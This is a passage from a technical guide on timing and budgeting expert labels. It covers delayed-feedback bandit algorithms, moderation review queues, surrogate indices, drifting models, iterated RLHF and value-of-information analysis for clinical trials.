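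### Why a policy gets stuck while it waits

Suppose a team uses the optimistic knowledge gradient to label 1,000 answers, with a flat prior on each, and requests 20 labels before the first verdict comes back. All the answers start with the same score, so the policy picks the first on the list. The counts don't change until a verdict arrives, so the policy picks the same answer 20 times. It then does the same with the second answer, so a budget of 200 labels covers only ten answers.

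Bandit algorithms that always pull the arm with the highest optimistic estimate have the same problem. Lancewicki and colleagues proved that with $K$ arms and a fixed wait of $d$ rounds, such an algorithm can incur extra regret proportional to $Kd$, because it may spend up to $d$ rounds on one arm before it learns anything new, then do the same with the next. It can need $K(m+d)$ rounds to see $m$ verdicts on each arm, while a policy that rotates among the arms needs about $Km+d$. With five models, 20 verdicts each and a wait of 100 rounds, that is 600 rounds against 200. Their own method rotates among the models still in contention and drops those that are clearly worse, and a fixed wait adds regret only of order $d$.

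Randomizing also solves the problem. Thompson's 1933 rule picks each arm with the probability that it is the best, so a model with a 60% chance of being the best gets about 60% of the answers while the service waits. In *Thompson Sampling with Unrestricted Delays* (2022), Wu and Wager tested the rule without adapting it to delays. In simulations with 20 arms, 20,000 rounds and a fixed wait of 250 rounds, its regret leveled off long before that of the optimistic rule or the rotating one. The advantage was small without a delay and widened as the delay grew. However, the extra regret from the delay grows in proportion to the number of arms in Wu and Wager's guarantee, but not in the rotating method's.

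A third approach fills in an assumed outcome for every pending label. *Parallelizing Exploration–Exploitation Tradeoffs with Gaussian Process Bandit Optimization* (Desautels, Krause and Burdick, 2012) uses a statistical model in which similar items have similar payoffs. The uncertainty that remains after an observation depends on which item the team chose but not on the result. The policy can therefore reduce its uncertainty as soon as it sends an item out, using the predicted average as a temporary result. That item and others like it then become less attractive, so the policy chooses a different kind of item next. Hu and Mussmann's made-up verdicts serve the same purpose within a batch.

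The policy can become overconfident because it acts on information it doesn't have yet. Desautels and colleagues widen the uncertainty ranges to compensate. They proved that the regret bound then grows by only a constant factor, whatever the batch size, as long as batches stay very small relative to the number of rounds. *Bayesian Optimization under Stochastic Delayed Feedback* (2022) instead counts each pending result as zero, which lowers the estimated payoff of the pending options and pushes the policy harder toward unexplored ones.

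### Verdicts whose timing depends on the result

An expert can often reject an answer as soon as one serious error turns up, but has to read the whole answer before accepting it. Suppose experts would accept 80% of model L's long answers, and after a day they have returned all of the rejections but only half of the acceptances. The observed acceptance rate is 0.4/(0.4 + 0.2), or 67%. Model S gives short answers with a true acceptance rate of 70%, and all its verdicts are back, so it looks better than model L even though it is worse.

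Lancewicki and colleagues handle this case by widening each model's confidence interval to allow for the missing verdicts. The added regret then depends on the time within which a share $1 - \Delta_{\min}/4$ of the verdicts arrives, rather than on a typical wait. Here $\Delta_{\min}$ is the smallest gap between the best model and a rival. With a gap of 0.1, that is the time until 97.5% are back. They also proved that no method can do much better. Wu and Wager found some settings of this kind in which Thompson's rule, used unchanged, had large regret. A team that scores only batches for which every verdict has arrived avoids the bias but must wait for the slowest expert.

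### A queue that the team creates

In the results above, the wait doesn't depend on what the team does. But if experts can read 50 answers a day and the team sends 100, the backlog grows by 50 a day and the wait gets longer. Lykouris and Weng modeled this problem for social media in *Learning to Defer in Content Moderation* (2024). They cite 2023 figures of 60 billion posts a month on Facebook and about 15,000 reviewers, or 4 million posts per reviewer each month.

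In their model, posts arrive one at a time, and software sees only a post's type, such as text or video with certain features. Each post has a harm score, which is positive if the post should come down and negative if it should stay up, and only a human reviewer can see it. The software makes three decisions:

1. It keeps or removes the new post.
2. It sends the post to the review queue or leaves it out.
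3. It picks the next post in the queue for review.

A wrong decision on a post causes a loss in every period until a reviewer corrects the decision or the post's lifetime $\ell$ ends and nobody looks at it anymore.

Suppose 30% of posts of some type have a harm score of +1 and the rest have −1. Keeping such a post costs 0.3 per period on average and removing it costs 0.7, so the software keeps it, at an expected loss of $r = 0.3$ per period. If posts live for 500 periods, leaving the post unreviewed costs 150. Lykouris and Weng's rule sends a post of type $k$ to review when

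$$\beta\, r_k\, \ell_k \ge Q_k,$$

where $Q_k$ is the number of posts of that type already waiting. The left side is the scaled loss from not reviewing the post, and the right side estimates how much the post will delay others. With $K$ types and a longest lifetime of $\ell$, they set $\beta = 1/\sqrt{K\ell}$. For two types and a lifetime of 500, $\beta$ is about 0.032, so the post in the example goes to review if at most four others of its type are waiting. If only 2% of a type's posts are harmful, a new one goes to review only when none is waiting. The reviewers then take the type with the largest product of queue length and review speed, oldest post first.

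The choice of $\beta$ balances two losses. If arrivals and staffing are steady, the rule loses at most about $1/\beta$ more per period on posts it doesn't send to review than an ideal plan with the same reviewers and no waiting. The rule also caps each queue at about $\beta\ell$ posts, so waiting adds a loss of at most about $K\beta\ell$ per period. These two bounds are equal when $\beta = 1/\sqrt{K\ell}$, which gives a regret per period of order $\sqrt{K\ell}$. Lykouris and Weng proved that in some cases any deterministic stationary policy must lose at least $\sqrt{\ell}/6$.

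Using software alone and sending every post to human review both have regret of order $\ell$. Suppose one post arrives in every period and a review takes two periods on average. The ideal plan reviews half of the posts and loses $r\ell/2$ per period, which is 75 in the example. Software alone loses 150. If every post goes to review, the queue grows by one post every two periods. Before long, each new post waits longer than its lifetime, so its verdict comes too late to matter, and the loss is at least 100. A lifetime four times as long quadruples the regret of these two policies but only doubles the bound for the queue rule.

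### Labels that help later posts

The rule requires $r_k$, which the software may have to learn from the reviewers' verdicts. The usual method would substitute an optimistic estimate. Lykouris and Weng constructed an example in which this fails. Half of text posts and 95% of videos are harmful, but text posts have lifetimes 96 times as long. Leaving a text post unreviewed is therefore so harmful that the text queue always stays longer than the video queue, and the reviewers almost certainly never see a video. With no verdicts on videos, the software estimates their average harm as zero and leaves them all up.

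Optimism fails here because its score counts only the loss a review prevents on the post under review. A verdict on one video would also correct the decision on every later video, but the score omits that benefit. A moderation team needs labels both to decide individual posts and to train a classifier.

Lykouris and Weng's remedy is a second queue that holds at most one post and takes priority over the first. A post enters this queue if the queue is empty and the confidence interval for the average harm of the post's type still extends clearly to both sides of zero, so the data don't yet show whether to keep or remove such posts. The number of posts entering grows only logarithmically with the number of periods, so the queue takes little time from other reviews. A further version learns from posts with similar features and groups types by review speed, which makes it usable when there are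 too many types to learn about separately.

They tested the rules in two simulations. In the first, they told the software how harmful each type was. About 0.6 posts arrived per period, and the reviewers could handle 0.45 per period in busy stretches and 0.1 in thin ones, or about 63% of the posts overall. The queue rule's regret stayed close to zero for all lifetimes from 50 to 500 periods. Five policies that ignored the queue did much worse, including one that adjusted to the changing arrival rates and staffing. Their regret generally rose in proportion to the lifetime.

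The second simulation ran for 100,000 periods with a mix like the text and video example, except that text posts lived only ten times as long as videos. The optimistic rule reviewed no videos, while the version with the second queue soon learned that most of them were harmful. The gap in regret was largest when videos lived neither very briefly nor almost as long as text posts. Mistakes on short-lived videos added little regret, and once videos lived long enough, the optimistic rule began to review them too.

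The model assumes that reviewers are always right, that each post's lifetime is available to the software, and that the harmfulness of each type never changes. The first assumption is the least realistic for expert annotation, where a disputed item may need a second or third reading and take up more of the queue.

### Outcomes that take months

When the result that matters is far in the future, such as whether legal advice holds up in court, a team can predict it from an early signal. The usual tool is the surrogate index, which Susan Athey and colleagues introduced. The team uses past data to learn how short-term measurements predict the long-term outcome, then compares the predictions for the new and old versions.

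Suppose that in past cases, 90% of the answers experts accepted held up a year later, compared with 40% of those they rejected. Experts accept 70% of the old model's answers and 80% of the new one's. The predicted share that holds up is 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.4 = 75% for the old model and 80% for the new one, so we can estimate a gain of five percentage points without waiting a year.

*Many Hands Make Light Work* (2026) names the two assumptions behind the method. Surrogacy means that, once the early signal is known, the long-term outcome doesn't depend on which version the user got. Comparability means that early and late results are related in the same way in the past data and the new experiment. If the new model wins acceptance partly by sounding confident, only 80% of its accepted answers may hold up. The true share of its answers that hold up is then 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.4 = 72%, so the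 new model is worse even though it scores higher on the index. Statisticians call this reversal the surrogate paradox.

Past data can also mislead when a hidden factor affects both results. For example, easy questions produce answers that experts accept and that also hold up. Part of the 50-point difference between accepted and rejected answers would then come from the questions, so raising the acceptance rate would gain less than the index predicts. *Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* (2024) points out that this can happen even if the early signal captures everything the new version changes.

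In *Evaluating the Surrogate Index as a Decision-Making Tool Using 200 A/B Tests* (2023), Netflix researchers compared launch decisions based on an index of early signals with the decisions that two months of data would have produced. Of the changes the index favored, 79% would also have launched on the two-month results, and the index found 65% of the changes that those results supported. Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating for the Long Term*, cite a Netflix analysis of 200 tests in which decisions at two weeks and two months agreed 95% of the time. These figures are compatible if the two-month results supported only about one change in ten, because most of the agreements would then be decisions not to launch. The 65% is more relevant to a team that cares most about finding the good changes.

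Sigerson and colleagues report on a workshop where 26 experts from 15 platforms and 4 universities agreed that an effect rarely changes sign over time, and that an outcome's own short-run value is often hard to beat as a predictor of its long-run value. They named changes to content quality as one of the exceptions. In one experiment, Facebook removed several quality terms from the formula that ranked posts for a random group of users. The terms against clickbait and ad-filled sites mattered most. After one month these users were more active by most measures, with about 0.4% more posts viewed, but after two years they were less active than other users. YouTube saw the opposite pattern when it ranked "trashy" videos lower. Watch time fell by 0.5% after three weeks but was above that of a comparison group after three months.

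This exception matters for annotation because expert labels usually measure quality. A team that replaces slow expert review with quick signals such as clicks could choose a version that users later abandon. Expert verdicts may be a better early signal, but the team still has to check them against final outcomes. It can keep a small random group of users on the old version long after the launch and use the results to correct the index as they come in, as expert checks correct a biased judge. Sigerson and colleagues conclude that nothing replaces a well-run long-term experiment. They prefer to learn the link between early and late results from past experiments, because records of ordinary use can mislead badly. In a 21-month test of advertising levels at the music service Pandora, estimates from such records were often biased and sometimes had the wrong sign. Few platforms have run enough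 long experiments to follow this advice, and a team that labels a few hundred items for each release is unlikely to have run any.

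## What if the labels change the model that produces the next items?

When a model is trained on experts' labels, a label can arrive after the version it describes has been replaced. Suppose experts review 50 answers a week and the team retrains the model on their labels every weekend. The experts accept 60% of the answers in the first week, then 68%, 74% and 80% in the next three. The average over all 200 labels is 70.5%, which is 9.5 points below the fourth week's rate.

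Retraining also gives labels a value that doesn't depend on any decision. Suppose 50 labels raise the acceptance rate by one percentage point, and each acceptable answer is worth $1. If the service will give another 100,000 answers, the better model adds $1,000, or $20 per label. If only 10,000 answers remain, it adds $2 per label. This is a reason to buy labels early, although waiting leaves them less time to go out of date.

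### How labels age

A team can allow for ageing by giving old labels less weight. Suppose each label's weight falls by 1% whenever a new one arrives, so the weights are 1, 0.99, 0.99² and so on, going back in time. A weighted average is as precise as a plain average of

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2}$$

fresh labels. If the weights shrink by a factor $\gamma$ per label, this number can never exceed $(1+\gamma)/(1-\gamma)$, which is 1.99/0.01 = 199 here. For a yes rate near one half, the standard error therefore never falls below about 3.5 percentage points. The first 200 labels are worth 152 fresh ones and the first 500 are worth 196. After that, new labels only replace what the old ones lose. Given two models near one half and five points apart, this team will rank them wrongly about one time in six, however many labels it buys.

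Slower discounting reduces the noise but makes the estimate lag behind the model. If the yes rate rises by one point per 100 labels, the 1% discount gives an estimate about one point too low. A 0.1% discount cuts the standard error to 1.1 points, but the estimate eventually lags by 10 points. A discount of about 0.5% is the best compromise here, with a standard error of 2.5 points and a lag of 2 points.

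A sliding window counts only the most recent labels. A window of 199 labels has the same precision and lag as the 1% discount, but it recovers fully from a sudden change after 199 labels. At that point, the discounted average still gives 14% of its weight to labels from before the change.

### The variation budget

Bandit algorithms designed for fixed arms can fail badly when the arms change. Garivier and Moulines (2008), in *On Upper-Confidence Bound Policies for Non-Stationary Bandit Problems*, proved that any policy with logarithmic regret on fixed arms must have regret of at least order $T/\log T$ when arms can change abruptly. Such a policy keeps regret low by rarely pulling the arms that look worse, so it takes a long time to detect when one of them becomes the best.

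How much a policy must lose depends on how much the arms move. Besbes, Gur and Zeevi (2014), in *Optimal Exploration-Exploitation in a Multi-Armed-Bandit Problem with Non-stationary Rewards*, measure this with a variation budget $V_T$, which caps the total movement over $T$ rounds:

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T-1} \max_a \left|\mu_{t+1}(a) - \mu_t(a)\right| \le V_T,$$

where $\mu_t(a)$ is the mean of arm $a$ in round $t$. A yes rate that climbs steadily from 0.6 to 0.8 uses 0.2 of the budget, and so does one that jumps there overnight.

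The best achievable regret, measured against a player who always knows the current best arm, is of order $V_T^{1/3}T^{2/3}$. A rough argument shows where the exponents come from. An average over the last $\tau$ labels has a random error of about $1/\sqrt{\tau}$. The arms move by about $V_T\tau/T$ during that window, so stale labels add an error of about that size. The two errors are equal when $\tau$ is about $(T/V_T)^{2/3}$, and each is then about $(V_T/T)^{1/3}$ per round. With 10,000 answers and $V_T = 0.2$, the window is about 1,360 labels and the total loss is about 270 acceptable answers, ignoring constants. If the arms keep drifting at a steady rate, $V_T$ grows in proportion to $T$, and so does the regret.

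Wei and Srivastava (2021), in *Nonstationary Stochastic Multiarmed Bandits*, proved that sliding windows, discounting and restarting at regular intervals all achieve this order. A team that doesn't know how fast its models will drift can use a second bandit algorithm to try out different window lengths. In a simulation in *Learning to Optimize under Non-Stationarity* (2018), this approach had much lower regret than a sliding window whose length was set without knowing the drift.

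### Drift that happens anyway

Bandit theorists call an arm restless if it changes whether or not anyone pulls it, and rested if it changes only when pulled. A vendor's updates to its model are restless change, while improvement from training on the team's own labels is rested change. The Gittins index applies only to rested arms. Labels are worth less if the model would improve without them, because the team could get the same improvement by waiting. To check whether it would, the team can keep a copy of the model that doesn't train on the new labels and compare the two.

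Experts' standards can drift too. *Pref-GUIDE* (2025) suggests that people who watch an agent learn may reward effort at first and expect results later. It found that people scored similar behavior inconsistently in tasks that needed longer exploration. A team can check for drift by mixing in answers that the same experts judged earlier.

### Arms that improve when pulled

In *Stochastic Rising Bandits* (2022), Metelli, Trovò and colleagues study arms whose expected payoff never falls. In the rested version, the $n$th pull of arm $i$ has expected payoff $\mu_i(n)$, with $\mu_i(n+1) \ge \mu_i(n)$. *Thompson Sampling-like Algorithms for Stochastic Rising Bandits* (2025) gives the optimal policy for a player who knows these curves, which is to pull only the arm with the highest average payoff over the whole horizon.

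The best arm therefore depends on the budget, as it did with annotators who improve with practice. Suppose model A has a yes rate of 0.70 and no longer improves, while model B starts at 0.50 and gains 0.002 per label until it reaches 0.90. If every answer counts, B is better only with a budget of more than about 200 labels. If only the final model counts, B is better after about 100. Sequential halving would probably drop B after ten labels, when its yes rate is about 0.52.

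Metelli and colleagues' algorithms have regret of order $T^{2/3}$ under certain conditions. Mussi, Montenegro and colleagues (2023), in *Best Arm Identification for Stochastic Rising Bandits*, adapted successive rejects to choosing one arm at the end. They proved that it works with a large enough budget, and that no method can avoid this requirement. For example, if two models improve identically for their first 50 labels and only one keeps improving, no method can tell them apart with 40 labels each. The theory also assumes that training never makes a model worse, which is often false for language models.

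### Predictions that change their own data

Training can also change the data on which the next model trains. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, write $\mathcal{D}(\theta)$ for the data that result when someone deploys model $\theta$, and define the performative risk as

$$\text{PR}(\theta) = E_{Z\sim\mathcal{D}(\theta)}\big[\ell(Z;\theta)\big],$$

where $\ell$ is the loss. The obvious procedure is to deploy a model, collect new labels, retrain on them and repeat. If this settles down, the result is performatively stable, meaning that no other model would do better on the data that this one produces.

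Suppose a team trains a model to forecast how often answers on some topic fail, and the service adds checks in proportion to the forecast. Without checks, 30% of answers fail, and for each percentage point in the forecast, the added checks lower the actual failure rate by half a point. A forecast of 30% leads to a 15% failure rate, so the retrained model forecasts 15%. The service then adds fewer checks and failures rise, so the next forecast is 22.5%. The one after that is 18.75%, and the forecasts settle at 20%.

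Perdomo and colleagues proved that retraining converges like this if the loss is smooth and strongly convex (shaped like a bowl) and the data respond weakly enough to the model. The remaining gap then shrinks by a constant factor each round. If any of these conditions fails, retraining may never converge. For example, if each forecast point prevented 1.2 points of failure, the forecast would alternate between 30% and 0% forever. One remedy that *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) describes is to penalize large changes between rounds. In this example, a team that moved its forecast only halfway to the retrained value each round would soon settle at about 13.6%.

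*Outside the Echo Chamber* (Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic, 2021) points out that a stable model can have a much higher performative risk than the best model. In the version that settles at 20%, the average squared error per answer is 0.160. A forecast of 27.5% would lower it to 0.149, because it triggers more checks and leaves fewer failures to predict. The paper gives conditions under which a team can minimize the performative risk directly, but its guarantees don't cover a language model trained on labels of its own answers, because the model's loss is not convex.

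### Refreshing labels as a language model changes

Developers often train language models by reinforcement learning from human feedback. People compare pairs of answers, a reward model learns to predict their choices, and the language model is trained to write answers that the reward model scores highly. The trained model writes answers that differ from the ones people labeled. As *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) explains, a reward model that is accurate on the old answers may be wrong about the new ones, and training pushes the language model toward answers that the reward model overrates.

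Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, tested whether new labels help when the total number stays the same. They trained one model on about 44,000 comparisons from the start of the project, and another on the same number, split equally among comparisons from that early set, comparisons of answers that an early reward model picked, and comparisons of answers from later models. Crowdworkers preferred the second model.

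In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) ran four rounds of labeling and retraining with small models. Each round added comparisons for 1,000 prompts, judged by a larger reward model instead of people. When training moved the language model far from its starting point, quality collapsed in the first round but held up in the fourth. Most of the gains came in the first three rounds. Restarting the language model from its original version each round was most reliable. Models that continued from the previous round often couldn't recover from earlier damage.

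Training the reward model on all the labels so far also worked better than using only the newest 1,000. A sample of the same size drawn from all rounds did only slightly better than the newest labels, so the benefit came mainly from having more data. Discounting old labels is therefore the wrong approach when training a reward model. An old label is outdated evidence of the current model's yes rate, but it is still a correct judgment of its answer, and the reward model can learn from it.

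Asghari, Chute and colleagues refreshed the model much more often in *Efficient Exploration at Scale* (2026). They trained a 9-billion-parameter Gemma model in four ways: with all labels collected at the start, with a full retraining every 25,600 labels, with small updates after every 64 labels, and with the same small updates plus selection of which answers to compare. In the fourth method, the model wrote 16 answers to each prompt, and 100 small networks attached to the reward model predicted which of any two answers a judge would prefer. The researchers then requested a label for the pair on which these predictions varied most. This method needed fewer than 20,000 labels to match the result of 200,000 labels collected at the start.

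The tenfold saving combines the effects of timing and selection, and Asghari and colleagues report large gains from each. Earlier methods with frequent updates improved and then collapsed. The researchers prevented this collapse by adding a small positive constant to the signal that reinforces each answer. The judge was another reward model, which also graded the final results, so the experiment doesn't show how well the method works with people who disagree or change their minds. Updating every 64 labels would also be impractical if experts took a week to reply.

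Li and Yan (2025), in *Towards Efficient Online Exploration for Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback*, give a theoretical reason to choose which comparisons to label. Their method requests labels where uncertainty about the difference between two answers matters most for improving the model. Its regret is of order $T^{(\beta+1)/(\beta+2)}$, or $T^{2/3}$ at $\beta = 1$, where $\beta > 0$ balances higher reward against staying close to the original model.

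Large projects with human annotators also refresh their labels, though they report less precise effects. *SAM 3D* (Chen, Chu and colleagues, 2025) describes how Meta trained a model to reconstruct three-dimensional objects from photographs. Annotators picked the best of eight candidate shapes, and good picks became training data for the next version. The model produced few usable candidates at first, so most came from other systems, but it eventually supplied about 80% of the annotated data. Its ratings in human comparisons rose almost linearly across versions about three weeks apart. But the team was also improving other stages of training, and when it added only more labels, each addition helped less. ByteDance used a similar loop for its image generator in *Seedream 2.0* (2025) and found separate rounds more stable than continuous updates, but gave no figures.

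Some methods adjust the reward model without buying more labels. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) corrects the reward model for the shift toward new answers. *Aligning LLMs with Domain Invariant Reward Models* (2025) adapts it to the current model's answers during training, which sped up learning in its experiments. These methods save expert time, but they can't supply a judgment about a kind of answer no expert has seen.

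### Early, late or evenly

Experiments with language models give good reason to save some of the labeling budget until after training starts, but less guidance on how to spread those later labels. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) collected an initial set and then the rest at a decreasing rate, with three quarters of the remaining labels collected by halfway through training. Collecting labels during training was important for summarization but not for simpler tasks such as changing the style of a text.

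Direct comparisons of schedules come from simulated robots with simulated judges. *B-Pref* (2021) kept the total number of judgments fixed and compared spreading them evenly across sessions with asking for more at the start or more at the end. Neither uneven schedule gave a big gain in most tasks. In *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* (2026), asking for more feedback early brought small gains when combined with a new way of choosing which behavior to rate, but it made competing methods worse.

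An even spread over several rounds is therefore a sensible default. A team with 1,000 labels could use 200 in each of four rounds of training and keep 200 for the final model. The last 200 can't be collected earlier because a release decision depends on how the final model behaves. They would estimate a yes rate near 0.8 with a standard error of about 2.8 percentage points. The number of rounds is less certain. Wolf and colleagues used 1,000 prompts per round and the other experiments used far more labels, so nobody has shown that 200 expert labels are enough to justify a round of retraining.

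## How does medicine put a price on evidence before collecting it?

Health economists have applied EVPI and EVSI to medical research since the 1990s. A clinical trial resembles a labeling project in which each patient's result is a costly, noisy label. The later decision is usually which treatment a health service will provide.

### From one patient's benefit to the size of a trial

The calculation first puts health and money on the same scale. Health economists measure health in quality-adjusted life years (QALYs), and one QALY is a year in full health. If a treatment gives a patient $E$ QALYs and costs $C$, and the health service will pay up to $\lambda$ for one QALY, the treatment's net monetary benefit is $\lambda E - C$. The UK's National Institute for Health and Care Excellence typically sets $\lambda$ between £20,000 and £30,000, according to *Value-adaptive clinical trial designs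 for efficient delivery of publicly funded trials* (Flight, Brennan and colleagues, 2025).

Suppose a new treatment is expected to give 0.1 more QALYs than the current one and to cost £2,000 more. At £20,000 per QALY, the health gain is worth £2,000, so the treatment's expected advantage is zero. Suppose also that its true average advantage is uncertain, with a normal prior that has a mean of zero and a standard deviation of £500. A health service that knew the true advantage would adopt the new treatment only if it was positive, which would gain about 0.4 × £500 = £200 per patient on average. The factor 0.4 is the average of a standard normal variable when negative values count as zero. The £200 is the EVPI per patient.

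The decision will apply to every future patient, so analysts multiply the EVPI per patient by the number of future patients, usually the yearly number of new cases times the years the decision will stand. With 1,000 cases a year for ten years, the population EVPI is 10,000 × £200 = £2 million, which is the most any study can be worth. The same calculation can rule out research. If the new treatment's expected advantage were −£1,000, two standard deviations below zero, the population EVPI would be only about £42,000.

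Now suppose a trial recruits $n$ pairs of patients and gives one patient in each pair the new treatment. The difference in net benefit within a pair has a standard deviation of £5,000, so the prior contains as much information as (5,000/500)² = 100 pairs. Before the trial, the posterior mean it will produce has a standard deviation of £500 × $\sqrt{n/(n+100)}$, and the factor of 0.4 applies again. If the trial costs £200,000 plus £2,000 per pair, its expected net benefit of sampling (ENBS), the population EVSI minus the cost, is

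$$\text{ENBS}(n) = 2{,}000{,}000\sqrt{\frac{n}{n+100}} - (200{,}000 + 2{,}000\,n).$$

| Pairs | Population EVSI | Cost of trial | ENBS |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | £1.15m | £0.30m | £0.85m |
| 100 | £1.41m | £0.40m | £1.01m |
| 150 | £1.55m | £0.50m | £1.05m |
| 200 | £1.63m | £0.60m | £1.03m |
| 400 | £1.79m | £1.00m | £0.79m |
| 785 | £1.88m | £1.77m | £0.11m |

The best trial has about 150 pairs, and anything from 100 to 200 does almost as well. The last row shows the size that a conventional calculation gives for an 80% chance of a statistically significant result if the true difference is £500. A trial of that size would cost almost as much as its results are worth.

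If the results take two years to arrive, they come too late for 2,000 of the patients, which lowers the best sample size to about 130 pairs and the ENBS to about £0.74 million.

*Prioritisation and design of clinical trials* (Heath, Hunink and colleagues, 2021) describes how Willan and Kowgier compared two sizes for a Canadian trial, which tested whether turning breech babies earlier in pregnancy avoids Caesarean deliveries. A conventional calculation had set the size at 730 women per arm. Willan and Kowgier valued each avoided Caesarean at $1,000 and found that 345 women per arm would maximize the expected net benefit of sampling (ENBS). The smaller trial would have cut the budget from about $2.8 million to $1.6 million and raised the ENBS from $179,000 to about $736,000.

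### Computing the value of a trial

The example has a simple formula because everything in it is normally distributed. Real analyses use an economic model that simulates survival, side effects and costs, and a formula is rarely available. The standard method is nested simulation. An outer loop draws a possible truth from the prior and simulates the trial result it would produce. For each simulated result, an inner loop draws many possible truths from the posterior and runs the economic model on each one, to find which treatment would then look best. With 1,000 simulated trials and 10,000 inner draws, that takes 10 million runs. At one second per run, the calculation would last 116 days. Strong, Brennan and Oakley (2013), in *Fast efficient computation of expected value of sample information*, blame these difficulties for the small number of published EVSI analyses, and they propose using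 regression instead. Jackson, Johnson and colleagues (2021), in *A guide to value of information methods for prioritising research*, explain the steps:

1. Draw several thousand possible truths from the prior, run the model once for each, and record the net benefit of every treatment.
2. For each truth, simulate one trial result and summarize it, for example as an average difference between the treatments.
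3. For each treatment, fit a flexible curve that predicts its net benefit from the trial result.
4. For each simulated trial, take the highest predicted net benefit. Average these values and subtract the expected net benefit of the best treatment without a trial.

The curve replaces the inner loop because it estimates the average net benefit for a given trial result. In the example above, the curve for 150 pairs would be a straight line with a slope of 150/250 = 0.6, so a trial that found an advantage of £1,000 would imply an expected advantage of £600. The same set of model runs can be used to evaluate many trial designs. *Assessing the value for money, from a policy maker perspective* used 3,000 simulated sets of inputs to evaluate 24 possible trials of an online weight-maintenance programme.

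*Efficient Monte Carlo Estimation of the Expected Value of Sample Information* (2016) uses moment matching. Across possible trials, the posterior mean varies in roughly the same way as the net benefit does under the prior, but with a smaller variance. An analyst can therefore move the simulated net benefits toward their average until they have the right variance. For 150 pairs, each value keeps 77% of its distance from the average. Nested simulation is needed only to estimate the smaller variance. *Estimating the Expected Value of Sample Information across Different Sample Sizes* (2018) extends the method to many trial sizes at once. In a comparison in *Calculating Expected Value of Sample Information Adjusting for Imperfect Implementation* (2021), moment matching needed 100 times fewer model runs than nested simulation for the same accuracy and was 6 to 60 times faster.

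An analyst can often skip the calculation. A trial usually measures only some of the model's unknowns, such as how well a treatment works but not what the disease costs society. The value of learning just those quantities exactly, called the expected value of partial perfect information, is an upper limit on the trial's EVSI. If that limit is low, the analyst can rule out the trial before anyone designs it, as *Calculating the Expected Value of Sample Information using Efficient Nested Monte Carlo* (2017) points out.

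### Trials that stop when more evidence is not worth its price

Researchers can also recalculate the value of evidence as trial results arrive. Flight and colleagues call such trials value-adaptive and focus on a design by Stephen Chick and colleagues. The design resembles Wald's sequential test, but its stopping boundaries depend on the cost of recruiting patients, the price of a QALY and the number of future patients. Researchers compute the boundaries with dynamic programming before the trial starts.

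The design allows for the pipeline, meaning patients who have been treated but whose outcomes have not yet been measured. At first the team recruits patients before any results are available. Once results arrive, the team compares the posterior mean with the boundary at each interim analysis and stops recruiting when the mean crosses it. The team then waits for the pipeline results before choosing a treatment.

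Because those results will arrive anyway, they reduce the value of recruiting another pair. Suppose that in the example above the team has measured 100 pairs and the treatments still look equally good. With nobody in the pipeline, one more pair would be worth about £100,000, because even weak evidence would break the tie. With 50 pairs in the pipeline, it would add about £5,000. With 150 it would add about £1,760, which is less than the £2,000 it costs. (These figures treat the next pair as the last one.)

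Forster, Brealey and colleagues (2021), in *Cost-effective clinical trial design*, applied this rule to data from ProFHER, a British trial that compared surgery against a sling for shoulder fractures. The trial recruited 125 pairs of patients at a total cost of about £1.47 million and found that surgery cost £1,758 more per patient and gave no more QALYs. The reanalysis used a prior with mean zero and the weight of only two pairs. Each pair cost an estimated £4,080, and because results took a year to arrive, 47 pairs were in the pipeline at a time. With an analysis after every ten results, recruitment would have stopped at 107 pairs, 60 of which had results. The estimated advantage of surgery was then −£1,110 per patient, and the pipeline results would have lowered it to about −£1,810. The recommendation would have been the same, and the trial would have saved about £73,000, or 5% of its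 cost.

Forster and colleagues also generated 5,000 versions of the trial by resampling its data. With a maximum of 125 pairs, trials using the rule recruited 73 on average and saved £210,000. The rule led to a recommendation of the sling in 91% of the versions, compared with 96% when every version recruited all 125 pairs. It allows a somewhat higher risk of choosing the worse treatment because reducing that risk would cost more than it is worth.

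Flight and colleagues compare ProFHER with two other UK trials. CACTUS tested computer-based speech therapy after a stroke, and HERO tested the drug hydroxychloroquine for arthritis of the hand.

| | ProFHER | CACTUS | HERO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs in the original trial | 125 | 95 | 124 |
| Best fixed number of pairs | 112 | 435 | 177 |
| Average number of pairs with the stopping rule | 73 | 166 | 174 |
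| Gain in expected net benefit from the stopping rule, compared with the original trial | 0.27% | 6.7% | 0.19% |

The rule does not always shorten a trial. HERO's data did not point strongly in either direction, so the rule rarely stopped it early. CACTUS was too small, and the rule would have added about £6.8 million in expected net benefit by recruiting more patients. The reported cost of that longer trial is £2.66 million for an average of 166 pairs, but the 435-pair version cost £2.82 million, so one of these figures is probably wrong. The percentages for the other two trials are small partly because they are shares of the total benefit to future patients. For ProFHER, 0.27% is about £140,000, almost a tenth of what the trial cost.

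These reanalyses had the advantage of taking research costs from finished trials. They also needed follow-up to be much shorter than recruitment, because otherwise few patients are left to recruit when the results arrive, and stopping early saves little. *Generalisations of a Bayesian decision-theoretic randomisation procedure* (Williamson, Jacko and Jaki, 2022) found a similar limit for trials that change which treatment new patients get, but only when every patient's result takes equally long. If the waits vary, some results arrive early enough to help.

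*A Pragmatic Bayesian Adaptive Trial Design Based on the Value of Information* (Dymock, Marsh and colleagues, 2026) proposes a simpler rule that works with any statistical and economic model. At each analysis, the team adds the benefit patients will get from current practice while the next batch of data comes in to the expected benefit of the best decision afterwards. The trial continues if this total exceeds the benefit of deciding now plus the cost of the batch. Including current practice matters because patients may be getting the worse treatment while the trial runs.

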